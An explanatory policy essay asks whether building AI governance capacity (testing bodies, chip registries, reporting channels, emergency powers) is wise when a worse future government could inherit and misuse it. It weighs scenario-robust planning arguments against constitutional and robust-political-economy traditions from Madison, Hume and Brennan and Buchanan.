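# Why AI governance capacity that is useful in every scenario also empowers whoever controls it

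## AI governance capacity and the argument about who controls it

AI governance capacity is the staff, information, legal authority and technical means that let an institution understand AI development and act on it. A government has some of this capacity if it employs engineers who can test a new model, tracks where the most powerful chips are, or has the legal authority to stop a dangerous system. Policy researchers often recommend building this capacity early because nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive or what problems it will bring, and a competent institution looks useful in almost any future. A tool is scenario-neutral if it helps across very different futures because it does not depend on one forecast or one purpose.

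Whoever controls a tool with no fixed purpose decides how to use it, and control can pass between people, parties, agencies or companies. An office that one administration sets up to find dangerous models could help a later one pick the best model for monitoring dissidents. People who agree that governments understand too little about AI disagree about what to do about this possibility. Some think it is a reason to build less governance capacity, or to put tighter legal limits on it. Others answer that a weak state leaves much of the same power with AI companies, whose leaders voters cannot remove.

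### Four tools

A testing body is a public institution that evaluates AI models, often before their release. Britain has the AI Security Institute. The United States has a small division of the Commerce Department, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Whoever controls such a body learns which models can find flaws in software or help someone make a weapon, and how well their safeguards hold up. Its staff may know these things before the public does, and the public may not even learn what the staff were looking for. CBS News, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), reported in September that the White House had finalized a voluntary framework in August for testing the most advanced models but had not released it.

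A compute registry is an official record of who holds advanced AI chips, where the chips are and sometimes what they are used for. ("Compute" means processing power.) The registry gives whoever holds it access, because an official who knows that a building houses a hundred thousand chips knows where to send an inspector and whom to ask for entry. Even a short registry can be informative because the industry is so concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, and Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026.

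A reporting channel is a legal route for companies or employees to give the state information about models, incidents or risks. Companies are usually required to report, so whoever controls the channel can compel disclosure. The law also protects employees who come forward from being punished by their employer. Officials learn things from both kinds of report that outside testing would probably miss, such as a failure that a company kept quiet or how well it is secured against theft.

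An emergency power lets the executive act faster, or with fewer checks, than ordinary law allows, and it gives its holder the ability to block. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill, sponsored by the California Democrat Ted Lieu, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. The bill followed a hacking incident involving an OpenAI model, and it would also let the government restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

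### Why robustness screens favour open-ended tools

A robustness screen is a procedure for choosing policies when nobody can agree on a forecast. The analyst lists a set of plausible futures and assesses how each candidate policy would do in each of them. Policies that do acceptably well across many futures stay on the list, even if they aren't the best choice in any single future. Analysts have several formal rules for deciding what counts as acceptable.

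*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence, which it defines mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Estimates of its arrival differ by decades, so the study sorts policies by how much each one depends on the date. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense if the date is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is far off. A third group of policies is worth having whether transformative AI comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a different technical approach from today's. For governments, these are technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends in the systems' capabilities, and forums for international coordination.

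A screen for policies that are useful in every scenario would pick governance capacity, such as a testing body, because specific rules depend on forecasts. For example, a law that requires a license for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute works well if compute remains a good sign of danger, and badly if small models catch up. A testing body's staff can look for whatever turns out to matter, so an analyst can credit the body, in every future, with the most useful thing it could do in that future. The resulting high score assumes that whoever runs the body will choose to do the most useful thing.

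Sarma and colleagues count "flexibility to pursue different objectives as circumstances evolve" among the qualities a good strategy needs. A successor with worse objectives would have the same flexibility. When they weigh the drawbacks of preparing too much, they mention money that could have gone elsewhere, compliance burdens that favour large companies, barriers to open-source development that concentrate power in a few laboratories, and research that never happens. These drawbacks all come from bad spending or bad regulation. They do not include the risk that a later government could turn the new capacity against its own citizens.

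### The argument in steps

The worry about controllers can be put as three premises and a conclusion.

1. A tool passes a robustness screen because people can use it for many ends.
2. The controller chooses among those ends.
3. Controllers change.
4. So the tool's value depends on who controls it later, and analysts who run these screens often hold that variable fixed.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026), an essay in favour of building capacity early, in effect disputes premise 1. A tool can be useful in many futures without being useful for many ends. A smoke detector works in a house, a factory or a ship, but it is not much help to an arsonist. Winter and Bullock think the same is true of safety evaluations, though they treat emergency powers as a real danger. The distinction seems right, so the argument has to be made separately for each tool. But the distinction loses some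 of its force when one government holds several tools at once, because officials can use a shutdown order far more effectively if they already know which models do what and which data centers run them.

People who believe in constitutional limits dispute at least the strong form of premise 2. They argue that whoever controls the capacity seldom has a free choice about how to use it, because statutes rule out some uses, courts can stop others, and a legislature can withhold funding. Much of the disagreement about AI governance capacity is about how well these limits hold against a determined executive, which is an empirical question.

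Almost nobody disputes premise 3. Elections change who is in control on a schedule, and control can also shift quietly between them. PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), reported in November that staff at CAISSI, which is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An informal arrangement like this needs no new statute, which shows how easily misuse of the test results could become possible, although a change in who hears them is not itself misuse.

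Assuming the same controller in every scenario can hide a policy's risks. Suppose a planner considers three futures, one with fast progress in AI, one with slow progress and one with a change of technique, and finds a compute registry acceptable in all three. If the planner then considers each future under a government that obeys the courts and under one that does not, there are six cases, and the registry may fail in the three where the government disobeys the courts.

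Keeping governments weak could also be dangerous. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that overpowers its people, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too feeble to govern. The paper argues that advanced AI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction, by giving the state new means of surveillance and control or by giving private actors so much capability that the state loses its authority over them. If this is right, doing nothing also leaves power with people who might misuse it. The planner who scored the registry under a good and a bad government would also have to score having no registry, under good and bad management at the companies that own the chips.

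### Racing, surveillance and entrenchment

Racing means sacrificing safety to speed up AI development and beat a rival. It is the hardest of the misuses to recognize, because a government can do it openly and with public support. Sarma and colleagues themselves say that robust strategy, for the government, means maintaining US competitive advantage. Wanting to be ahead becomes racing only when officials, for the sake of speed, give up tests or safeguards they would otherwise have insisted on, and reasonable people will disagree about when that has happened.

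Misusing surveillance means collecting information about what people do, what they say and whom they know in order to control them. Stead and Hobbs list mass surveillance and targeted repression among the ways AI could strip a population of political power, alongside coups and the gradual erosion of democracy.

Entrenchment means using public power to make oneself hard to remove from office or to challenge. Stead and Hobbs use the term "structural entrenchment" for a more extreme condition, a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. In one of the mechanisms Stead and Hobbs describe, a ruler with loyal AI systems would need these people less and so have less to fear from them.

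The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Tool | Racing | Surveillance | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | Staff skip the slower safety tests so that a domestic model comes out before a foreign one. | Staff rank models by how well they spot critics of the government, and the police buy the winner. | Officials publish damaging results only for companies that support the opposition. |
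| Compute registry | Officials find chips in use for safety research and press the owners to hand them to a national project. | Police consult the records of chip use to learn what a newspaper is working on. | The government finds the data centers that its opponents rely on and has the power company disconnect them. |
| Reporting channel | Officials bury incident reports that would slow the national project. | Officials widen incident reports to include users' conversations. | Officials learn which employees complained about a government contract and press the company to dismiss them. |
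| Emergency power | The executive declares an emergency and suspends safety rules until the country has overtaken its rival. | A ministry orders a company to remove the safeguards that stop its model from tracking individuals. | The executive shuts down an AI service that the opposition uses, a week before an election. |

Some of these misuses are much more plausible than others. Surveillance through a testing body is implausible because the body's files are about models, not people. A registry would be of little use to the police if it listed only owners and addresses, but could be very useful if it recorded what each customer runs. Misusing emergency powers requires less preparation than the other misuses, since a single order may be enough, and the election may be over before a court can hear the case.

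### Madison and Weingast on the strong state

Constitutional writers faced this problem too. *Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 essay probably by James Madison in support of the proposed US Constitution, argues that government would need no controls if angels governed. Because people govern, it says, a constitution must give the government enough power to control the governed and then "oblige it to control itself".

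Madison's main control on government was its dependence on the people, but experience had taught that this was not enough, so *The Federalist No. 51* also recommends "auxiliary precautions." It proposes dividing power among several offices that can check one another, and tying each officeholder's interest to the rights of the office, so that an ambitious official has a selfish reason to resist when another branch encroaches. This is a clever reply to premise 2 because it doesn't require finding good controllers. However, it works only if the other branches know what is going on. Congress and the courts will hear within hours about an order to shut down a popular model, but they may never hear how the executive used a confidential test result.

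Two centuries later, Weingast (1995) applied the problem to markets in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*. A state needs strength to protect people's property, and the same strength lets it take the property away. Good economic policy does not solve this, because the next government can reverse it. Citizens need a credible commitment, meaning institutions that penalize any ruler who breaks the promise to respect property. Weingast studied how limited government arose in England and the United States and gave much of the credit to federalism, which leaves authority over the economy with regional governments that the central government cannot easily override.

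His dilemma is about coercive strength, so it fits emergency powers and compulsory reporting better than a laboratory that measures models. But the point about successors applies to all four tools. A government's good intentions in building a testing body matter only to the extent that it can bind the next government.

People respond to this argument in four ways. Some doubt that most governance capacity is easy to abuse, and would build it now, before anyone knows what it will be used for. Others would deny today's government any power they would not trust a worse one with. A third group argues that if the state lacks these tools, the power stays with private companies. A fourth would build the tools but write limits on their use into law from the start, so that the limits also apply to whoever controls the tools later.

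## The case for building capacity before its use is known

Winter and Bullock make the fullest case for building governance capacity now and deciding later how to use it. In their April 2026 essay, they argue that governments should hold off on strict rules and use the time to get good at regulating. They call this "optionality" because it keeps many responses available, and "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. They disagree both with people who would leave AI to the market and existing law and with people who want strict rules soon, such as a licensing regime that would let companies develop only systems they had already proved safe.

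### Four assumptions and a very large budget

The argument for building capacity early starts from four assumptions. There is a real possibility that the next ten years will bring transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how society should respond. A technology this powerful, with military uses, will eventually need some government oversight. And a government needs years to build institutions that could provide it.

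Winter and Bullock leave others to defend the first assumption. They support the third with the example that someone can believe governments overregulated nuclear power and still not want private citizens to buy nuclear weapons. Their argument depends most on the fourth, because a government that could assemble a competent regulator in a month would lose little by waiting.

Winter and Bullock give several reasons to expect long lead times. AI companies can pay orders of magnitude more than governments for the same people. It takes time to set up secure testing and to draft powers that are both flexible and lawful. Congress is also slow, and passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. People tend to notice exponential trends late. The International Energy Agency spent over a decade predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly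 25% a year. Winter and Bullock think that if officials start building capacity only when the danger is obvious, the best time to act will probably have passed.

Writing detailed rules early would not solve this, because such rules go out of date. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million, so the law would have missed it. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature.

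Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should spend an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital on keeping their options open. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the expected benefit from a 5% chance of improving how society handles the most important invention in history justifies the cost a thousand times over. They worry about harming innovation, but hardly at all about the cost to taxpayers.

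This calculation includes only two outcomes, wasted money and some good. It should also include harm, which an institution can do whether or not transformative AI arrives. Winter and Bullock accept that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress stalled, but a redundant agency may well stay open and keep its staff, files and legal powers. Winter and Bullock do limit their argument to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, so someone has to show that a measure meets this condition before using the argument to justify unlimited spending on it. Sarma and colleagues are more cautious in their RAND study. They warn that this style of reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any level of precautionary spending, because its defenders can always point to a possible catastrophe.

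### What they would build

Most of the measures are modest. Companies would publish some safety information and send more sensitive details to an agency in confidence, and auditors would later check whether the companies were following their own safety policies. Winter and Bullock show how light a reporting duty can be by citing a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They say it would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

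They would also protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. California's current law on catastrophic AI risks protects only employees whose job is to deal with those risks. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover disclosures about "substantial and specific" dangers to public health, public safety or national security.

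The US testing body, formerly called CAISI, would get a firm basis in statute, a wider mandate and more money. Its British counterpart has roughly ten times the funding. Governments would hire more top experts than they currently need, and could keep a reserve corps of outside specialists for emergencies. They would also help companies protect their models from theft, since a government cannot control how people use a model that a foreign state has already copied.

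Winter and Bullock would also let an agency define which models a law covers, so that the definition can keep up with the technology. They oppose overriding state AI laws before Congress has settled on a federal approach. A broad override would be hard to reverse, and it would remove the only AI laws that American legislatures have passed. A 2025 proposal would have overridden state laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

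### The hammer and the abusive government

One objection is that regulators with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock call this a legitimate concern and don't promise that nobody will abuse the powers. Still, they think it short-sighted to prevent overregulation by making the regulator ineffective. They would rely instead on the elected branches to supervise it, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. They add that information-gathering, whistleblower protection, evaluations, hiring and better security at AI companies are not the kind of weighty powers that are easily abused. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) says that companies should benefit too, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies might prefer a government that can regulate competently and narrowly.

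A narrow grant of authority, overseen by Congress and the White House, is a good answer to overzealous regulators. It is a weaker answer to a president who wants to misuse an agency, because White House oversight is then part of the danger. Winter and Bullock's list of harmless measures also omits the power to define which models a law covers, a power that would let officials decide who has to comply. They discuss it elsewhere in the essay and call worries about unaccountable agencies reasonable, but they propose the same narrow authority and oversight.

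They separately consider the objection that a government might deliberately use its new capacity to entrench itself and punish its enemies, and they are "basically convinced" that this danger should seriously constrain the powers a government gets. They therefore do not propose wider emergency powers, such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. They see the government's dispute with the AI company Anthropic as an example of how the executive branch can turn such powers on a domestic company. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

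Winter and Bullock's main reply, though, is that many policies would make a government better at protecting its citizens "without symmetrically increasing" its capacity to threaten them. They give safety evaluations as their example.

A little arithmetic shows what this claim needs. Let G be the good a tool does under a controller who uses it well, L the harm it does under one who misuses it, and p the chance that the controller is the good one. Leaving money aside, the tool is worth building if

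p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

If the harm (L) would be as large as the good (G), the public needs more than a 50% chance of a good controller. If the harm would be three times as large, it needs more than 75%, and if the harm would be a ninth as large, it needs more than 10%. An increase in dangerous power that is slightly smaller than the increase in protective power therefore proves very little, since the required chance is still 44% when L is four-fifths of G. The claim supports building a tool regardless of who wins the next election only if L is a small fraction of G.

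L should include the harm the tool could do in combination with everything else the government has, including existing emergency powers. Winter and Bullock decline to expand the Defense Production Act, but a future president would still have it. L should also account for a successor who changes the tool's instructions, since a reporting rule that covers five companies and their safety tests this year could cover more companies and topics later. It should exclude any harm the successor could have done just as easily without the tool.

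Several of the measures do well on this test. Better security at AI companies mostly hinders thieves. Published safety reports give a bad government little that its critics don't also have. Confidential reports are riskier because only officials see them. Skilled staff are hard to score because they can work on almost anything. So the claim is probably true of many items on the list, but it does not cover all of them.

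### How widely others share the recommendation

Sarma and colleagues arrive at a similar list by studying forecasts. They argue that evaluators need access to a model before its release, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists. They admit that much of the preparation will not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right, and take this as a reason to start immediately. If transformative AI is decades away, they think early investment will still be worthwhile because it strengthens American leadership in AI. That makes the investment look safer to an American planner, and also means the capacity has a competitive use from the start.

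Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, borrow a method from defense planning. They collect varied scenarios involving loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats and AI-enabled cyberattacks. They then list 65 capabilities a government might need, such as the ability to contain a model already in use. For each scenario, raters judge whether the government would need each capability, whether it could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. Raters also score how much the capability would help and how much harm its use would cause. A capability is "no-regret" if, across many scenarios, it helps at least partly and does no severe harm.

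So far they have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they consider the results tentative. Two capabilities, mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every decision rule they tried. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could decisively change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed AI qualified in 32%, the highest share.

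The pilot also gives some support to the point about lead times, since raters thought a government without specific preparation could seldom produce what it needed quickly enough. The gap between need and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Mengesha and colleagues add that laws in the EU and California already require companies to report serious incidents or risks, but that these reports do little good if nobody in government can act on them.

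But these ratings assume that a well-meaning government controls the capability. To decide when in a crisis a capability would be used, raters ask whether "a good-faith government" would agree to use it. One of the paper's decision rules, called "misuse-averse", admits only capabilities whose use takes state money and effort and does not endanger third parties. The rule therefore measures the side effects of proper use, not deliberate misuse. Assuming good faith is awkward in the scenarios about concentration of power, because the government may be the one concentrating it.

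In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want capacity for a much more drastic purpose, which is to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. Their proposed "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means for such a halt, which could last for decades. They recognize that there may be no consensus for a halt now, but they think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. They add that the same monitoring and enforcement would help against terrorism and other threats that worry people who doubt the extinction argument.

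Barnett and Scher rate the risk that each of their scenarios ends in bad lock-in, such as a stable global dictatorship. They rate this risk as medium for the Off Switch and a later halt, the same as for a world that continues roughly as now, and high for a US national project to dominate AI.

Winter and Bullock consider a treaty banning frontier AI development bad policy and politically unrealistic for now. They tell readers who disagree to support the measures they propose anyway and keep campaigning for more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants near-term policies that, among other things, avoid creating a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. Its proposals, set out in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, include both technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust each other and ways to extend the American lead over China.

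This much agreement is good evidence that governments lack something important, but it does little to show that the capacity would be safe. People who want to halt AI and people who want their country to win the AI race can support the same office because each group imagines it working for its own side.

### One registry for a slowdown or a race

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, known for detailed forecasts of AI development, describes what it thinks should happen. Under its Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down existing ones, then move nearly all the chips to data centers that both can audit. The project estimates that the search would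 find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Supporters also expect the plan to reduce the danger from powerful governments. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the concentration of AI power in countries and companies among the problems that a slower pace is meant to ease.

Marsh describes Plan B in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that does not state the project's official position. Under Plan B, the United States has no strong agreement with China and tries to build a lead of at least a year, which it uses to make AI safe. It cooperates with willing AI projects and sabotages the others, including Chinese ones. Marsh thinks Plan A is much safer, partly because leaders in a race can more easily claim that they need exclusive access to the best models, which helps them amass power.

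Marsh recommends a chip registry because a deal could collapse if either side suspected the other of hiding chips. He thinks the United States could start one right away. Intelligence agencies could find most large data centers abroad, since these are big and run hot, and the government could probably use the Defense Production Act to collect the information at home. But officials pursuing Plan B would want the same records. They could use the domestic entries to find chips to gather into a national project and the foreign entries to find data centers to sabotage. Marsh is wary of preparing for either step, because it could make racing more attractive to the United States and a deal less likely.

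Marsh also proposes funding the development of equipment that lets a data center run approved AI models but not train new ones. This proposal is tied more closely to one strategy. The equipment would be very useful for enforcing a slowdown, but it would do little for a country trying to train the best model first, unless its government used the equipment to hold back other developers at home.

Marsh also wants more AI experts in the federal government, and he concedes that they could help the executive take control of the AI industry. He considers this a minor drawback because he thinks the United States is "structurally fairly coup-resistant" and much of the danger comes from the heads of AI companies acting in secret. The drawback is minor only if he is right about the country's resistance to coups.

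### Who holds the option

Building capacity under uncertainty is like buying a financial option, which is the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, with no duty to do so. Apart from what it cost, an option cannot be worth less than zero to its holder, who can always let it lapse. Similarly, a government with a testing body and good information can act if AI turns out to be dangerous, and can leave its powers unused if it doesn't.

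Citizens pay for the option but officials hold it, so the analogy fails when the two want different things. Let u measure how good an action is for citizens, with u = 0 for leaving the tool idle. A competent controller who wants what citizens want will choose the action with the highest u in each future. Because the controller can always leave the tool idle, the highest u is never below zero, and neither is its average across futures, so the argument doesn't need a forecast. A controller with different aims chooses the action that scores highest on another scale, v, and that action can have any value of u, including a very negative one. This controller leaves the tool idle only when using it would bring no personal advantage.

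The guarantee requires shared aims, but they are not quite enough. A well-meaning controller can still misjudge a situation, which is the hammer objection again. Other countries may also react to the option's existence, as Marsh fears China would if the United States prepared to race.

Winter and Bullock's best reply is that, if their third assumption is right, the state will step in once AI matters enough to national security, whether or not it has prepared. They cite a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, that Washington will suddenly recognize AI's importance and take over its development in a crash program like the Manhattan Project. A government with good information and competent staff would have alternatives to such a takeover and more time to let the public weigh in, so on this view an unprepared government is also a danger to democracy.

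They could add that protection takes more skill than abuse. Finding a subtle flaw in a model's safeguards requires rare expertise, while threatening a company may require only a lawyer and a press release. If so, refusing to build a testing body would badly hurt a good government while barely slowing down a bad one. Most of the harm would have happened anyway, so L in the arithmetic above is small. The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues fits the claim that protection takes skill, since the raters found protective capabilities hard to improvise. But they did not rate how hard abuse would be to improvise, and a government that plans to stay in power has longer to prepare than one facing a sudden crisis.

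The reply is stronger if several institutions hold the options. Marsh proposes a temporary joint committee of Congress with the power to subpoena AI companies, because Congress contains many viewpoints and changes less abruptly than the executive. Winter and Bullock defend state laws and public reporting, which also give options to people outside the federal government. Sharing options works well for information that can safely be published, but less well for chip registries and confidential reports, which governments will want to keep secret for security reasons.

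## The case against powers that a worse government could inherit

Sharing a power among several institutions is one safeguard against its misuse. A simpler one is never to create the power. People who favour this ask whether they would accept a proposed power in the hands of the worst government they can realistically expect. If not, they would refuse it to the present government too, however much they trust it.

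### Designing for knaves

The rule is much older than AI. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave", meaning someone who cares only about private interest. He didn't believe that most people are like this, and he found it strange that "a maxim should be true in politics, which is false in fact". He explained it by how people behave in groups. Concern for their honour keeps most people fairly honest in private life, but a politician who acts dishonestly for the party wins its approval and soon learns to ignore what opponents think. Because assemblies decide by majority vote, an assembly with a self-interested majority acts as if none of its members cared about the public.

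Assuming the worst looks like cheap insurance. The economists Farrant and Paganelli (2005), in *Are Two Knaves Better Than One?*, compare what happens when the designers of a constitution guess right and wrong about the people who will run it:

| | Officials are knaves | Officials are angels |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written for knaves | Nobody is worse off. | The rules make no difference, or they cost some efficiency. |
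| Rules written for angels | The losses are large. | This is the best outcome. |

For AI, much depends on how much harm could follow when a well-meaning government lacks a power it needs. If it cannot stop a company from releasing a model that helps people make a pathogen, the harm could be far greater than some lost efficiency. So opponents of new powers need to show either that such dangers are unlikely or that society can handle them without a central power.

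Hume concluded that power should be divided so that one group's selfishness restrains another's, not that governments should have little of it. He thought that the House of Commons, which controlled the money, could have taken over the whole British constitution, but held back because many of its members wanted offices that only the Crown could give them. He also saw why it is hard to decide how much power to give one person. Kings and ministers differ in ambition and ability, so the same power can be "too great in one hand" and "too little in another".

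### Why bad controllers count for more

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defend Hume's maxim in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*. They compare a constitution to a building contract. Someone who wants a house looks for a builder with a good reputation, then has a lawyer write the contract as though the builder were a rogue, because the contract is there in case the builder cheats.

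They also argue that planning for average behaviour understates the danger. Suppose half of all monopolists charge the price that maximises their profit and the other half charge the lower, competitive price. An economist who models the average monopolist will put the price halfway between the two. But the loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output. If a monopolist who charges the profit-maximising price causes a loss of 100, the modelled average monopolist causes a loss of 25. The true average loss is 50, twice the model's estimate, because half of the monopolists cause a loss of 100 and half cause none.

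A planner could easily make the same mistake about governments by scoring a chip registry under an administration of average honesty. The test p > L / (G + L) avoids this by scoring good and bad controllers separately, but it treats p, the chance of a good controller, as fixed. Brennan and Buchanan give a reason to doubt that p is fixed. If a government auctions a monopoly, the people who plan to exploit it most will be among the highest bidders. Political offices likewise attract people who place a high value on power. If they are right, a new power over AI companies makes an office more attractive to people who would abuse that power, and p falls.

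Brennan and Buchanan admit that strict rules also block good actions. A constitutional requirement to balance the budget would restrain reckless politicians, but it might sometimes stop far-sighted ones from stabilizing the economy. Their point about accelerating losses can also support the case for state power, because the damage from an epidemic can grow faster the longer officials take to respond. A planner who worries about the worst cases therefore has to consider governments that are too weak to act as well as wicked ones.

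### Two meanings of "robust"

These ideas gave rise to a school of thought called robust political economy, named by analogy with statistics. According to Cowen's (2016) *Introduction*, a guide to the school's ideas, the economist David Levy noticed that robust statistical methods give up some accuracy to limit the size of errors. Robust institutions would likewise give up some of the good that well-meaning officials could do in order to limit the harm that others could do.

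Boettke and Leeson, in *Liberalism, Socialism, and Robust Political Economy*, distinguish the "easy case" for an institution from the "hard case". The easy case assumes that the people running the institution are benevolent and well informed. The hard case drops both assumptions, and an institution is robust if it still works in that case. They separate the two assumptions because good intentions do not supply knowledge. The economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek granted for the sake of argument that socialist planners meant well, but argued that they still could not know enough to direct an economy. Mark Pennington's 2011 book *Robust Political Economy* extends the test to welfare, the environment and other fields. His conclusion, quoted in Knowledge Problem's *Book Review*, favours private property, a market economy and limited government.

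Scenario planners and robust political economists mean different things by "robust". Scenario planners test a policy against different ways AI might develop, and usually hold the government's motives fixed. Robust political economists vary the government's motives and knowledge instead, and pay less attention to the technology. An office that could order any AI model off the market might pass the planners' test easily and fail the economists' test badly. A ban on all government testing of AI models might do the reverse.

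Pennington complains that people who favour regulation often compare the market at its worst with the government at its best. But robust political economists could make the opposite mistake with AI. Hayek showed how prices carry knowledge that no planner has. When steel is scarce, its price rises, and car makers adjust without having to learn why. But a buyer can't learn from a model's price that it could help a stranger make a weapon, so someone has to test for that, and companies that profit from the model may not want to publish the results.

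### What the critics would do about severe risks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, spent much of 2026 warning about government power over AI companies. In June, soon after the White House set up a supposedly voluntary program for testing the most advanced models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. The restrictions barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, and Anthropic responded by shutting both off for everyone. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that they were unavailable for 18 days.

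Writing for Cato in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) objected that nobody in the industry had seen the restriction coming and that the public heard about it from Anthropic. He added that other companies had models with similar abilities, so a consistent government would have restricted those too. In October, Londoño (2026) wrote in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies "faces few clear limits" and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, argues that if the White House has to approve each model, one administration might demand safeguards against cyberweapons, and a later one might use the same approval to restrict speech.

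Cato sees some role for government. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) largely welcomed a voluntary document in which the White House and leading companies set out a path to self-regulation. A month later, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (2026), he argued that the threat of a presidential veto could push a Congress that wanted heavy regulation toward lighter rules. In the Washington Examiner, he rejects licensing and says that the government already has the means to work on serious dangers with developers, who have shown that they are willing. This argument is weakest when a developer is unwilling, because a voluntary test can show that a model is dangerous but gives nobody the authority to stop its release.

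Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has long argued for "permissionless innovation", which means letting people try new technologies by default unless regulators can show serious harm. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he asked Congress to rely on flexible standards and agencies' existing powers over their own sectors. A medical regulator would handle medical AI, for example, and a transport regulator would handle self-driving cars. This seems sensible for most harms, but much less convincing for a general-purpose model that could help cause a pandemic, because the danger belongs to no single sector and compensation afterwards would be far from adequate. Thierer also wants federal law to override state AI rules, which would remove some of the rival authorities that Hume relied on.

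The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. They oppose keeping powerful models in a few trusted hands, because such limits are hard to enforce and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies. They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesperson or a fraudster, so they would put the main defenses outside the model, such as in email filters. Their proposals include incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They accept a good deal of governance capacity and object mainly to powers that restrict who can build or use AI.

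Resilience takes time to build, and some threats may arrive before it is in place. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, since even a small hospital could have AI agents installing patches and watching its network day and night. But attackers may adopt AI sooner. He is less sure about biological weapons. He thinks restrictions on what models will answer can "buy time" to build other defenses, but won't work forever because openly available models keep improving. On his view, resilience needs some restriction at first, at least for biology.

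Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to speed up the development of protective technology. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he calls this "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized and several related words. His examples include air filtering, vaccines, more secure software and tools that help people judge whether information is true. An air filter removes viruses no matter who is in power, and a bad government can do very little with it, so L is close to zero in the arithmetic used earlier. Buterin also thinks that when defense is easy, people have less reason to rely on a strong central authority for protection.

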